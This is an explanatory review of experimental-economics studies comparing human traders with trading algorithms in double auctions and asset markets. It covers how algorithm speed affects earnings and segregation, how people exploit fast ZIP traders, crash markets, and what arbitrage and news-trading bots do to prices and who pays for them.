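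The sessions of 7 March are hard to reconcile with this argument. The algorithms had the same fault and ran at the same two speeds and others, but people earned 9 to 14 percent more than the algorithms at every speed. Fast algorithms evidently didn't confuse these students. The students had more practice than the 2011 subjects, who each traded in only one session, and their units arrived in a different order, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The claim that fast algorithms lower efficiency therefore depends mainly on an unpublished pilot and seven sessions with a faulty program.

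This also weakens the case for a machine-only regime on real exchanges. Johnson and colleagues cited the Bristol work as additional support because slow algorithms had produced an efficient market and fast ones an inefficient one, but only the 2011 sessions show that contrast.

### Do faster algorithms earn more?

The algorithms' speed had no consistent effect on earnings. In the corrected sessions, the algorithms earned 1.8 percent more than the people with a sleep time of 0.1 seconds, 1.4 percent more at 1 second, 1.8 percent more at 5 seconds and 0.4 percent more at 10 seconds. These differences between speeds could easily have arisen by chance. Across all 23 rounds, the algorithms earned an average of 1.3 percent more than the people.

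That is far smaller than the 20 percent in the earlier experiments, although the fastest algorithms here acted ten times as often. The most likely reason is that units arrived a few at a time, as in the later sessions for Foresight's review. Some of those sessions used the faulty program, but the ones that used the corrected program also suggest that a gradual supply shrinks the algorithms' lead. The students also had up to an hour of trading in which to improve.

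An algorithm can earn less by acting too fast. Bao and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Steven Gjerstad compared patient and impatient versions of the GD algorithm in markets with people. The patient version, which waited longer before submitting a new order, earned more. Algorithmic buyers that submit new bids too quickly push up the price they pay. On average, both versions earned more than the people, and efficiency was usually above 99.5 percent.

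### How to measure segregation

One thing did vary with speed in the corrected sessions. Cartlidge and Cliff (2013), in *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, counted how often people traded with people, algorithms with algorithms, and people with algorithms. Half of the buyers and half of the sellers were people, everyone traded anonymously, and each person had an algorithmic counterpart with identical units. If the market matched buyers and sellers at random, the chance of a trade between a person and an algorithm would be

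(½ × ½) + (½ × ½) = ½

The first product is the chance that a human buys from an algorithm, and the second is the chance that an algorithm buys from a human. The market is segregated if these mixed trades make up clearly less than half of all trades. The actual shares were as follows.

| Sleep time | Trades within a group | Trades between a person and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 58.5% | 41.5% |
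| 1 s | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| 5 s | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 10 s | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The benchmark of one half assumes that people and algorithms trade equally often. If people instead make a share *h* of all purchases and the same share of all sales, random matching gives

share of mixed trades = 2*h*(1 − *h*)

This is largest when *h* is one half, so mixed trades become rarer if either group trades more than the other. The effect is too small to explain the result at 0.1 seconds, however. The algorithms would have had to make about 71 percent of all purchases and sales to bring mixed trades down to 41.5 percent. But the people earned 97.5 percent of their potential profit in those sessions, so they must have traded nearly all of their valuable units.

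Chance is the other possible explanation. Theory predicts 144 trades in a round, and with that many, random matching would typically move the share of mixed trades about four percentage points above or below half. One round at 41.5 percent would therefore prove little. Cartlidge and Cliff treated each round as one observation and tested whether the average within-group share differed from one half:

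t = (average share − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the share between rounds and *n* is the number of rounds. A large t means the gap is large compared with the usual variation. At 0.1 seconds, all six rounds had a within-group share above one half, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.0005. At the other speeds, the share did not differ from one half by a statistically significant amount. In a direct comparison of 0.1 with 10 seconds, the probability was 0.0011, or one in 924, which is how often all six rounds in one group would rank above all six in another by chance.

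These probabilities are somewhat too low because they treat the rounds as independent. The 23 rounds came from only four groups of people, and a student who liked to post offers and wait would probably have done so in all six rounds. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the fastest algorithms traded with people less often than the slowest ones did.

### Is it a phase transition?

The laboratory results look little like the regime that Johnson and colleagues describe. Even with the fastest algorithms, people took part in mixed trades more than 40 percent of the time. The change with speed was also gradual, as Cartlidge and Cliff acknowledge. If human reaction time were a threshold, the within-group share should drop between 0.1 seconds and 1 second and then stay level. It fell by 4.3 points over that range, but it also fell by 6 points between 5 and 10 seconds, both far slower than a person's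 reactions. With so few rounds, the exact sizes of these drops are unreliable, but they give no sign of a threshold.

The market also produced no crashes or spikes shorter than a second. Cartlidge and Cliff explain that it was too constrained to do so. Each trader could only buy or only sell, so nobody could speculate, and the experimenters controlled when units arrived and at what prices traders could profitably trade them. They therefore call segregation "proxy evidence" for the transition. But in the rounds where segregation was strongest, prices were as close to equilibrium as in the other rounds and efficiency was just as high, so the sessions give no reason to think that segregation makes a market unstable.

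### Does speed alone separate people from algorithms?

The design of the sessions may explain the segregation. Every four seconds, one human buyer, one human seller and their two algorithmic counterparts each received a new unit at the same moment. The algorithms woke as soon as a unit arrived. If the units were profitable, the two algorithms could agree on a price before either person had typed an order, leaving the two people to trade with each other. Fast and slow algorithms would probably separate in the same way with no people present. The IBM sessions also fit this explanation. Bao and colleagues report that the algorithms there tended to trade with each other first, even with sleep times of 1 and 5 seconds.

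Sleep time is an imperfect measure of speed because all the algorithms woke when a unit arrived or a trade took place. Even an algorithm with a sleep time of 10 seconds could react quickly to these events. Sleep time had more effect on how often an algorithm revised its offers between events. Cartlidge and Cliff noticed that slow algorithms left offers unchanged for longer, which gave people time to accept them. They proposed further sessions in which trades would no longer wake the algorithms.

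Whether fast algorithms trade with people depends on who posts offers (the makers) and who accepts them (the takers), as well as on speed. The best evidence comes from the faulty sessions of 7 March. In just over 60 percent of all trades there, an algorithm accepted a person's offer, and this was the most common kind of trade at every speed, including 0.1 seconds. People had learned to post an offer at a good price and wait, and the faulty algorithms kept accepting. Mixed trades were therefore more common than they would be under random matching, even though the algorithms were just as fast as in the corrected sessions two weeks later.

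The same applies to real exchanges, where people's limit orders wait in the order book alongside those of algorithms. Investigations of longer crashes also describe a mix of human and algorithmic trading. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* summarises the official report on the sudden price swing in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014, which found no single clear cause and stressed how strongly human and algorithmic traders depended on each other. People had time to react during that event, so it doesn't refute Johnson and colleagues, but it does suggest that people can be involved in a market's most damaging moments.

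The laboratory speeds are also far below those that matter most on exchanges. In 2016, a US exchange introduced a delay of 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. The fastest algorithm at Bristol paused for almost 300 times as long.

### Taking turns or trading in real time

Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) also conclude that the results of such experiments depend heavily on whether traders take turns or can act at any moment. Their own sessions all ran in real time, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from other work, such as GDX's weaker results against ZIP in real time.

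In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) studied this question in simulations without people. The simulator they started from has every trader act once per step in random order, so a slow algorithm reaches a good offer first as often as a fast one. They measured how long each algorithm takes to calculate and changed the simulator so that faster algorithms could act sooner. AA then lost to Shaver, which improves on the best current price by a penny, even in the simple kind of market AA was designed for. Being faster didn't always increase an algorithm's profit, because the effect depended on which other algorithms it faced.

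The Bristol sessions compared two orders in which units could arrive. In about half of the corrected rounds, the most profitable units came first and the sequence repeated every 72 seconds, as in earlier experiments. In the rest, the same units came in random order, which is closer to a real market. Early prices were further from equilibrium in the repeating rounds, because the first traders had a lot of room to bargain and no earlier prices to guide them. Individual profits also differed more from what theory predicts in these rounds. The algorithms with a sleep time of 0.1 seconds were significantly more efficient than the slower ones only in the repeating rounds. Cartlidge and Cliff treat that advantage as a product of the artificial schedule until further experiments show otherwise.

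## Can people exploit trading algorithms, and do they improve with practice?

In the IBM and Bristol experiments, half the buyers and half the sellers were algorithms, and the algorithms usually earned more than the people. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2025) changed this mix in *Speed traps*, running 137 markets under 17 conditions with 746 students at Wuhan University in China. In some conditions, people took nearly all the gains from trade.

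The algorithms were all ZIP traders. Fast ones could revise their offers about once a second and slow ones about every five seconds, as in IBM's experiments. Each market ran for eight periods of two and a half minutes, and each student took part in only one market. The values and costs were the same in every condition and gave an equilibrium price of 260, a volume of 18 units and a total surplus of 2,110, which buyers and sellers would share almost equally at that price. The researchers told everyone that computer traders might be present.

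### People and algorithms on both sides

Two of the conditions repeated IBM's layout, with three people and three algorithms on each side and matched values. The table shows how much of the possible surplus each group of three earned.

| Algorithms | Human buyers | Algorithmic buyers | Human sellers | Algorithmic sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24.8% | 29.9% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Slow | 32.1% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 17.9% |

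On average, a human buyer earned 36 units less per period than the corresponding fast algorithm, about a fifth of a buyer's equilibrium earnings, while a human seller earned 29 units more. The test statistics are the largest possible for eight sessions, so each difference must have had the same sign in every session. With buyers and sellers combined, the six fast algorithms earned only 2 percent more than the six people, and the six slow ones earned 7 percent less.

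Peng and colleagues call the IBM result "knife-edge" because it seems to depend on the exact make-up of the market. But IBM ran only one session with fast ZIP traders, so the two experiments may not disagree as much as the 20 percent lead at IBM suggests.

The split between buyers and sellers probably comes from the start of each period. A ZIP trader bases its first offer on its own value or cost, and with the values and costs used here, early prices were too low. In the session that Peng and colleagues plot, periods opened almost entirely with trades between two algorithms. Fast buyers got to the low offers first, and many of those offers must have come from fast sellers, so much of the buyers' extra profit may have come from other algorithms. Across all sessions with fast algorithms, 35.5 percent of trades were between two algorithms, compared with 25.9 percent in sessions with slow algorithms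 and the 25 percent expected from random matching.

### Algorithms on one side only

In most of the other conditions, all the buyers were algorithms and all the sellers were people, or the reverse. Each market had six buyers and either six sellers, two (a duopoly) or one (a monopoly). The table compares how much of the surplus people, slow algorithms and fast algorithms kept when each played the same role against human traders.

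| Role | People | Slow algorithms | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Two sellers | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% |
| One seller | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50.2% | 53.4% | 17.5% |
| Six buyers facing two sellers | 37.1% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
| Six buyers facing one seller | 18.3% | 17.4% | 1.95% |

Fast algorithms did far worse than people in every role. With six traders on each side, the fast algorithms' best session was worse than people's worst. Even a fast algorithm with a monopoly kept a smaller share than six human sellers competing with each other. No difference between people and slow algorithms was statistically significant, including the slow monopolist's apparent lead.

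Human monopolists facing fast buyers earned 97 percent of the surplus, while charging everyone the same price would have earned them at most 89 percent. Each unit in a double auction can sell at a different price, and these sellers got close to the most that each buyer could pay. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. It is rare in practice because sellers don't usually know what each buyer would pay. The human monopolists didn't know either, but they only had to keep their offers high until the buyers raised their bids to meet them.

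Almost none of this shows up in allocative efficiency, which was between 96.4 and 99.3 percent in all the one-sided markets. Efficiency was lowest, at 94.5 percent, in the monopoly without algorithms. *The Competitive Market Paradox* (Gjerstad, 2006), the working-paper version of the 2007 experiment with patient and impatient algorithms, calculates how little efficiency falls when the price is slightly off equilibrium. In that experiment's market, a price two units above the equilibrium of 96 lowers the total surplus only from 1,212 to 1,208, but sellers then earn 674 and buyers 534, instead of equal amounts.

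### Why fast algorithms give away so much

A ZIP seller that cannot find a buyer lowers its price, and a fast one does this more often. As a simplified example, suppose a seller asks 260 while the best bid is 200, and each revision closes 30 percent of the gap. If the buyers do nothing, then after *n* revisions

ask = 200 + 60 × 0.7ⁿ

After five seconds, a slow algorithm has revised its ask once, to 242, while a fast one has revised it five times, to 210. A person who takes five seconds to decide therefore gets a much better offer from the fast seller without bidding more.

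Several fast sellers make this worse for each other. When one posts a low ask that nobody accepts, the others lower their prices too. Peng and colleagues also speculate that offers then accumulate on the algorithms' side of the order book, and that prices tend to move against the side with more offers waiting.

In a balanced market, a person who waits for a fast seller to lower its price may lose the unit to a fast buyer. A one-sided market has no fast buyers, so the person's only rivals are other people, who also need several seconds to act. This would explain why the same program did reasonably well in the balanced market and so badly in the one-sided one.

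Following IBM's design, the fast algorithms also reacted to rejected offers, while the slow ones ignored them. A slow seller therefore didn't cut its price just because someone else's offer had failed. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from acting every second and how much from conceding after rejected offers. Testing a fast algorithm that ignored rejected offers would separate the two effects.

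Gjerstad's experiment changed the pace alone. His algorithms chose their prices with a modified version of the GD rule, and each then waited a random time before submitting its offer. Leaving out an adjustment for recent prices, the average wait was

wait = β × (1 − 0.95 × *t*/180) / S

where *t* is the number of seconds since the start of the three-minute period, and S is the profit the algorithm expected from the offer. Gjerstad set β to 250 for impatient algorithms and 400 for patient ones. With an expected profit of 40, an impatient algorithm would wait about 6 seconds at the start of a period and a patient one 10 seconds. Halfway through, the waits would be about 3 and 5 seconds.

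He ran 23 sessions with six people and six algorithms each, five sessions with only people, and 30 simulations. The patient algorithms' advantage held for both buyers and sellers. He estimated that replacing all the impatient algorithms on one side with patient ones raised that side's earnings relative to the other side's by about a third. The result also held in the final period, when prices had long settled. But more than half of the data came from simulations, so the estimate partly describes how algorithms do against each other.

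Gjerstad's human buyers did about as well as the impatient algorithms, but the human sellers did worse. He had corrected 18 typing errors, such as a bid of 1115 instead of 115, and the people's results would have been worse without these corrections. Fourteen of the errors had led to trades between a person and an algorithm.

Nine of the mixed sessions were one-sided, and the algorithms earned more than the people in all nine, so having one side of a market to themselves does not by itself make algorithms easy to exploit. Gjerstad's traders slowed down once the best offer on their own side had reached the average of recent prices, when a further concession would have cost them most. ZIP traders did not slow down in this way.

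Too much patience can also reduce a trader's profit. Peng and colleagues ran simulations with different values and costs, in which fast algorithms replaced the human buyers. A slow monopolist sold at a higher average price than a fast one (345 versus 307) but earned slightly less, because it often ran out of time before selling all its units.

### Who improved over the eight periods?

Peng and colleagues also estimated how earnings changed from period to period. The table, calculated from their straight-line estimates, shows what the human side as a whole earned in the first and last periods, out of a possible 2,110.

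| Human side | Against people | Against slow algorithms | Against fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers | 991 → 1,065 | 727 → 1,176 | 1,805 → 1,525 |
| Two sellers | 1,492 → 1,092 | 1,136 → 1,274 | 1,971 → 1,924 |
| One seller | 1,702 → 1,513 | 1,632 → 1,801 | 2,013 → 2,079 |
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 1,101 → 1,019 | 1,175 → 1,155 | 1,956 → 1,581 |
| Six buyers facing two sellers | 576 → 992 | 529 → 1,033 | 1,675 → 1,426 |
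| Six buyers facing one seller | 257 → 513 | 164 → 292 | 1,396 → 1,363 |

In markets with six traders on each side, people earned the most from fast algorithms at the beginning, before they had practiced against them. The algorithms then recovered part of their losses. By the last period, people's extra earnings, compared with a market of only people, had shrunk by about two fifths for sellers and a third for buyers.

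The cause of this recovery is unclear. ZIP traders adjust to the prices they observe, but that alone doesn't explain it, because the same fast buyers recovered almost nothing against two human sellers and nothing against one. Six human sellers may have undercut each other, so the algorithms learned from falling prices, while a monopolist had no reason to lower prices. Rivalry among people can't be the whole explanation, because six human buyers facing a single fast seller kept nearly all their advantage.

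In the duopolies and monopolies, the gap between human and fast algorithmic sellers narrowed mainly because human sellers failed to keep their prices up. When six human buyers faced two sellers, they initially earned 1,100 more from fast algorithms than from people. By the end, the difference was about 435. Better prices from human sellers accounted for 416 of the decrease, and the algorithms' recovery accounted for the other 249.

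People improved most clearly against slow algorithms. Six human sellers started well behind the slow algorithmic buyers and ended slightly ahead of them. Sellers in the all-human market gained much less over the same eight periods, so familiarity with the screen probably explains only part of the improvement. Two human sellers also earned more and more from slow buyers, while two sellers facing human buyers earned less and less. This suggests people learned to hold out for higher prices and the algorithms paid them.

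In the balanced markets, human buyers started about 68 units per period behind the fast algorithms and ended only about 4 behind. This estimate measures only the gap, so it doesn't show whether people traded better or the algorithms traded worse, though both are plausible. The algorithms may have traded worse because, as prices settled, there would have been fewer cheap offers for the fast buyers to take at the start of a period.

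But practice doesn't remove the differences between people. Tai, Chen and Yang (2018), in *Cognitive ability and earnings performance*, placed one person at a time in a market full of algorithms and measured each subject's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with higher scores earned more, and although the gap narrowed over time, it was still significant at the end.

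The high scorers were better at taking extra opportunities for profit and avoiding bad trades, and they tended to bid further below what a unit was worth to them. Bao and colleagues report that subjects earned more against algorithms that adapted to the market than against ones that quoted their true values and costs. This is surprising if adaptive algorithms are tougher opponents. One possible reason is that waiting can get a better price from an adaptive algorithm but not from one that always quotes the same price.

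### Did people know they were exploiting an algorithm?

Several results in *Speed traps* suggest that students who earned a lot from fast algorithms more likely did so just because they were slower than the algorithms than because they had worked out how the algorithms behaved.

Before trading, the students took a cognitive reflection test, made up of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. Students with higher scores were better at telling whether their market included algorithms, but they didn't earn more. This suggests that recognising the algorithms wasn't the key to exploiting them.

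The simulations contained no people. Slow ZIP buyers facing six fast sellers earned 88.7 percent of the surplus, while fast buyers facing the same sellers earned about 55 percent. A slow ZIP buyer cannot identify what kind of trader it faces or plan to outwait it, yet its share was similar to the 84 percent that human buyers earned from fast sellers in the laboratory. The simulations used different values and costs from the laboratory, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that slowness is enough to produce a result of this size.

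People's earnings from fast algorithms were already extremely high in the first period, when they had barely had a chance to study how the algorithms behaved. This also suggests that those earnings did not depend on learning to exploit the algorithms. People's earnings from slow algorithms rose with experience, so they may have learned to exploit those. But the students could also have learned that someone would eventually accept a high ask, without knowing or caring whether the buyer was a program.

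Results for other abilities are mixed. Students who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, a common test of understanding what others are thinking, mostly earned less in competitive markets, except in the one-sided ones. Two versions of a follow-up paper, *Cognitive Abilities and Individual Earnings in Hybrid Continuous Double Auctions* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2024), report different effects of reaction speed. The version that covers balanced markets in more detail reports that faster people earned more there, while the other reports that fast reactions lowered earnings when algorithms were present.

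Some students may still have figured out how the algorithms worked. A researcher could test this by telling one group exactly how the algorithm works and comparing its earnings with those of a group that knows nothing about it.

### People in a market that crashes

Waiting works well when the other side keeps making better offers and the value of a unit is fixed. Asset markets, where the price can collapse, raise the question of whether people can cope with conditions that the algorithms handle badly. In *Humans, Robots and Market Crashes*, Feldman and Friedman (2008) put students into a simulated stock market designed to produce bubbles and crashes.

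The traders didn't bargain with each other here. A formula set the price:

price = V × ū²

V is the share's fundamental value, about 17, and ū is the average fraction of their wealth that traders have invested in the share, with richer traders counting for more. If everyone invests all their wealth and borrows nothing, the price equals V. If traders borrow to invest 20 percent more than they own, ū is 1.2 and the price rises to about 24.

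The algorithms bought when a slightly larger holding would have raised their payoff and sold when it would have lowered it, and they traded faster when the effect was larger. After recent losses, the algorithms put a larger penalty on risk, so a fall in the price could lead to selling, which lowered the price further. Feldman and Friedman counted a crash whenever the price fell to half or less of its highest level in the previous 26 simulated weeks.

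In nine sessions, usually with five students each, students could buy or sell at three speeds and paid higher transaction costs for trading faster. Overall they earned less than the algorithms, even after the researchers charged the algorithms the same costs. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the students didn't do significantly better than someone who kept the initial shares and never traded.

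But the students earned more than the algorithms in the periods with the most crashes, at least in markets with five people and five algorithms. The advantage was statistically significant in the two versions with standard transaction costs. Feldman and Friedman suggest that people may look further ahead and trade against the crowd. Some of their data fit this explanation. Students tended to sell early in a crash and buy toward its end. They also had a stronger tendency than the algorithms to buy when the price was below fundamental value and sell when it was above, although nobody had told them that value.

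The comparison has a weakness, because the students influenced which periods had many crashes. In the markets with ten traders, crashes were more frequent with five students present than with algorithms alone. The students could therefore have done relatively well in conditions they had helped to create, so their better results in those periods are little evidence of whether human traders would protect a market from a crash.

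In markets with 30 traders, neither one student nor five had a significant effect on the number of crashes. Feldman and Friedman describe this as a difference between small and large markets, but the share of people also differed, from half of the traders in the small markets to at most a sixth in the large ones. Fifteen people among 30 traders might have been just as disruptive as people were in the small markets, but the experiment didn't test this.

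Experience seems to have reduced disruption in the small markets with standard transaction costs, where crashes became significantly less frequent over the session. Crashes showed no such trend in the other conditions, including small markets with lower transaction costs, where students used the fastest buying and selling speeds more often.

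## Do arbitrage and news-trading algorithms make prices more accurate, and who pays for it?

The algorithms described so far each traded in a single market. Many trading firms also run algorithms that profit from a particular kind of pricing error. The classic example is arbitrage, which means buying a claim at one price and selling an equivalent claim at a higher price for a riskless gain. Economists have long argued that arbitrage makes prices more accurate, because these trades push the low price up and the high price down. However, the algorithm's profit has to come from other traders.

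### Two shares with linked dividends

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, tested three arbitrage algorithms at Newcastle University, using a design that Charness and Neugebauer (2019) had developed. People trade two shares, A and B, in separate double auctions that run side by side for ten periods. At the end of each period, share A pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 with equal chance, or 24 on average. Share B always pays 24 more than share A. With *t* payments left, the fundamental values are

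FV of A = 24*t* and FV of B = 48*t*

Everyone knows that share B will pay 24*t* more than share A, though nobody knows what A will pay. B is therefore worth exactly 240 more than A at the start.

Suppose someone offers to sell A at 300 while someone else bids 600 for B. A trader can buy A, borrow a B share and sell it, which brings in 300. The trader then owes B's dividend every period, but A's dividend covers all of it except the fixed 24. Over ten periods that comes to 240, so the trader keeps 60 whatever the dividends turn out to be. In general,

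gain = bid for B − ask for A − 24*t*

If B is too cheap relative to A, the trader does the opposite and buys B while selling A.

The subjects could have done this themselves. Each started with 1,300 units of cash and four shares of each kind, and could borrow up to 2,600 more units and sell up to eight borrowed shares of each kind. But in Charness and Neugebauer's markets, people generally failed to exploit such opportunities.

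Angerer and colleagues ran 40 sessions with 344 people, usually nine to a session. Each group went through the ten-period market three times. Sixteen groups traded without an algorithm, and the other 24 traded with one of three kinds, eight groups each:

- The fast taker accepted both offers the moment an arbitrage opportunity arose, before anyone could see it on the screen.
- The slow taker did the same, but only if the opportunity still existed after people had taken four more actions in the market.
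- The maker created opportunities by copying people's offers from one market to the other.

For example, if someone bid 250 for A at the start, the maker would draw a random profit margin between 0 and 120. With a margin of 40, it would bid 250 + 240 − 40 = 450 for B. If someone then sold it a B share at 450, it would sell an A share to the first person at 250 in the same instant. It would have paid a net 200 and would receive 240 in dividends. The maker waited for two more human actions before posting such a bid, posted it only if it was the best in the market, and withdrew it if the original bid disappeared.

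### What happened to prices

To measure how well the two prices fit together, Angerer and colleagues compared B's average price in each period with A's average price plus the correct difference:

price gap = average over the ten periods of | P_B / (P_A + 24*t*) − 1 |

With A at 300 and B at 600 in the first period, the gap is 600/540 − 1, or about 0.11. They measured accuracy separately, as absolute mispricing divided by the share's average fundamental value.

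| Algorithm | Gap between the two prices | Mispricing of A | Mispricing of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| Slow taker | 0.182 | 0.311 | 0.251 |
| Fast taker | 0.184 | 0.386 | 0.289 |
| Maker | 0.095 | 0.341 | 0.217 |

All three algorithms brought the two prices closer together, the maker most of all. The evidence for the slow taker is a little weaker, because chance alone would produce such a difference 6.6 percent of the time.

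Even the fast taker, which took every opportunity immediately, left a considerable gap. Prices can be inconsistent over a whole period without being inconsistent at any one moment. If A trades at 300 early in a period, and B trades at 600 a minute later when the offers for A have risen to 360, the average prices are 60 units out of line but nobody could have earned a riskless profit. Spreads were also wide, at around 70 percent of the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so prices could move a lot without creating an opportunity.

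Only the maker clearly brought prices closer to fundamental value. For share B, whose fundamental value averages 264, typical mispricing fell from about 100 units to 57, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. For share A, the evidence for the maker is borderline, and average mispricing was lower with the slow taker. Average mispricing with the slow taker was also lower than without an algorithm for both shares, but when sessions were ranked by mispricing, there was no difference between the two groups. A few badly mispriced sessions probably raised the average for markets without an algorithm.

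Angerer and colleagues had cautiously predicted that none of the algorithms would affect accuracy, and they were surprised that the maker improved it. They suggest that by duplicating offers, it added buying pressure when prices were below fundamental value and selling pressure when they were above it. Prices in these sessions were mostly too low, with or without an algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maker would shrink a bubble. The researchers could not explain the low prices. Charness and Neugebauer had used the same instructions in California, and their prices were slightly above fundamental value.

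### Consistent prices and correct prices

Arbitrage fixes the relation between two prices, but two prices can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. In the twin-share market, no opportunity exists at

price of A = 24*t* + *x* and price of B = 48*t* + *x*

for any *x*. If A costs 400 and B costs 640 at the start, both are 160 too expensive, but the difference is the correct 240 and an arbitrage algorithm has nothing to do.

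Angerer and colleagues quote the economist Andrei Shleifer's version of the traditional argument for arbitrage, which says that arbitrage brings a security's price in line with its fundamental value as long as the security has a close substitute. This assumes that the market prices the substitute correctly. In the laboratory, the same nine people trade both shares, so they are likely to make the same mistake about both.

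A 2005 experiment by Thomas Rietz, described in a survey by Bao and colleagues, shows that an algorithm can make prices more consistent but less correct. People traded green and blue shares over 15 rounds. After each round, a draw from a bag of 14 green and 6 blue balls determined which colour paid $0.50 and which paid nothing, so a green share was worth $0.35 on average and a blue one $0.15. Anyone could buy or sell a pair of shares, one of each colour, for $0.50 with the experimenter, because a pair always paid that amount.

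When people's bids for the two shares added up to more than $0.50, the algorithm bought pairs from the experimenter and sold the shares separately. When the asks added up to less than $0.50, it bought the shares and returned them as a pair. The instructions explained this to the subjects.

Prices were usually too high without the algorithm and came down with it, so that a pair of shares cost about what it should. But green shares now traded below their predicted value and blue shares above theirs. Suppose green had traded at $0.37 and blue at $0.17, each $0.02 too high, which makes the sum $0.04 too high. If the algorithm's trades lead to prices of $0.30 and $0.20, the sum is correct but each price is off by $0.05. The algorithm doesn't correct these errors, because it earns nothing when the two prices add up to $0.50.

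The algorithm also took part in most trades, and both trading volume and volatility rose significantly. People ended up with less balanced holdings than in markets without the algorithm. By this measure they were exposed to more risk, because holding equal numbers of green and blue shares carries no risk.

In *A test of the Modigliani-Miller theorem, dividend policy and algorithmic arbitrage*, Neugebauer, Shachat and Szymczak (2023) found the same separation in a market with two long-lived shares. Modigliani and Miller had argued that investors should not care when a company pays its dividends, because paying more now leaves less to pay later. To test this, the researchers gave each share four known dividends, two of +50 and two of −50, in random order. After the fourth, one share paid a final 100 or 300 with equal chance, and the other paid 200 more.

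In half of the groups, both shares paid their dividends in the same order, so one share was always worth 200 more than the other. In the other groups, the orders were independent, and the difference changed from period to period. For example, if the cheaper share paid +50 in the first period and the more valuable one paid −50, their remaining dividends would add up to −50 and +50, respectively, and the difference would be 200 + 100 = 300. Everyone could work this out because the screen listed the remaining dividends.

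Thirty-two groups of eight people took part in Spain, and some groups traded alongside a fast taker like the one in Newcastle. With identical dividends, the price difference between the two shares was correct on average with or without the algorithm. With independent dividends, it was correct on average only with the algorithm. People could apparently price a constant difference correctly without help, but not one that kept changing. Even with the algorithm, price gaps remained within individual periods and cancelled out only on average. Both shares traded well away from their fundamental values, and the algorithm had no apparent effect on that.

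Arbitrage may improve prices' accuracy more when it connects today's price to a date when the value will be clearer. In a 1992 experiment that Bao and colleagues summarise, Glenn Harrison gave traders futures contracts on a share that lasted eight periods, and an algorithm arbitraged between the futures and the share. He concluded that such algorithms could shorten periods of mispricing. A futures price for the last period depends on only one remaining payment, so people may find it easier to get right than the share price.

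Bao and colleagues conclude that most experiments suggest arbitrage algorithms "enhance mispricing", but from the studies they describe, they clearly mean that the algorithms reduce it. This holds mainly for the consistency of prices, and even that fell when Grossklags and Schmidt did not disclose that an arbitrage algorithm was trading.

### What arbitrage cost the traders

Trading in the twin-share market only redistributes money, so the algorithm's gains came entirely from people's losses. A trader's starting cash and shares had an expected value of 1,300 + 4 × 240 + 4 × 480 = 4,180.

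| Algorithm | Arbitrage trades per period | Gain per trade | Gain per ten-period market | As a share of one trader's endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow taker | 1.0 | 36 | 329 | 8% |
| Fast taker | 3.1 | 35 | 993 | 24% |
| Maker | 4.9 | 25 | 1,220 | 29% |

Even the maker cost each person only around 3 percent of their endowment, because about nine people shared the loss. Angerer and colleagues consider this moderate, and it is small compared with the differences in earnings between people. A trader who made ten percentage points more of their trades by accepting offers, instead of posting them, earned over 400 units less per market, about three times an average person's share of the maker's gains.

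The fast taker is harder to defend than the maker because it cost people three times as much as the slow taker without bringing prices any closer together. Its extra profit came from opportunities that people would often have removed through their own trading, probably without meaning to, before the slow taker could act.

The researchers also checked whether the algorithms hurt some people more than others. People who scored well on the cognitive reflection test earned more, and those who repeatedly bought and sold the same share within a period earned less, but adding an algorithm didn't significantly change either pattern. The estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

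An algorithm can also make money from people within a single market by trading ahead of their orders. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Berger, DeSantis and Porter (2020) with two such algorithms, which the researchers did not announce. One reacted to market orders. If the two best asks were 100 and 101, a buyer who sent a market order should have paid 100, but the algorithm bought the unit at 100 and sold it to the buyer for 100.9, just below the next ask. The other reacted to limit orders. If the best ask was 100 and someone bid 101, it bought at 100 and sold to the bidder at 101.

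The researchers reported better market quality, including more trades and more bids in the order book. The rise in trading volume is weak evidence of a benefit, because each intervention turns one trade into two. In these examples, the seller still receives 100 and the buyer still gets the unit but pays 0.9 or 1 more, so the intervention creates no surplus. The algorithm would benefit people only if the market improved enough in other ways to offset the buyer's loss.

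### Algorithms that react first to news

Arbitrage algorithms compare prices without estimating what a share is worth. News-trading algorithms trade on new information about its value. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) studied the effects of a news-trading algorithm that receives public news at the same time as everyone else but reacts instantly.

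In each round, eight traders bought and sold shares for 100 seconds. A share was worth either 20 or 80 at the end of the round, with equal probability, and an announcement between 40 and 60 seconds in revealed which. Five traders received an extra 10 for every share they held, so each time one of them bought a share from one of the other three, all eight traders together gained 10. The other three started with 20 shares between them, so the largest possible gain was 200 per round.

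One of those three was a large trader with 12 of the 20 shares. A person played this role in ten groups, a market-order algorithm in another ten and a limit-order algorithm in the last ten. The experiment had 220 people, who each played 20 rounds. Those who faced an algorithm knew that the large trader was a computer but not how it traded.

The market-order algorithm accepted any offer it could profit from and never posted one itself. When the news arrived, it immediately checked the whole order book. If the news was bad and a person had already bid 50, the algorithm sold them a share now worth 20. It gained 30, and the person lost 30, or 20 if they were one of the five who valued shares more highly. Traders call such out-of-date offers stale orders.

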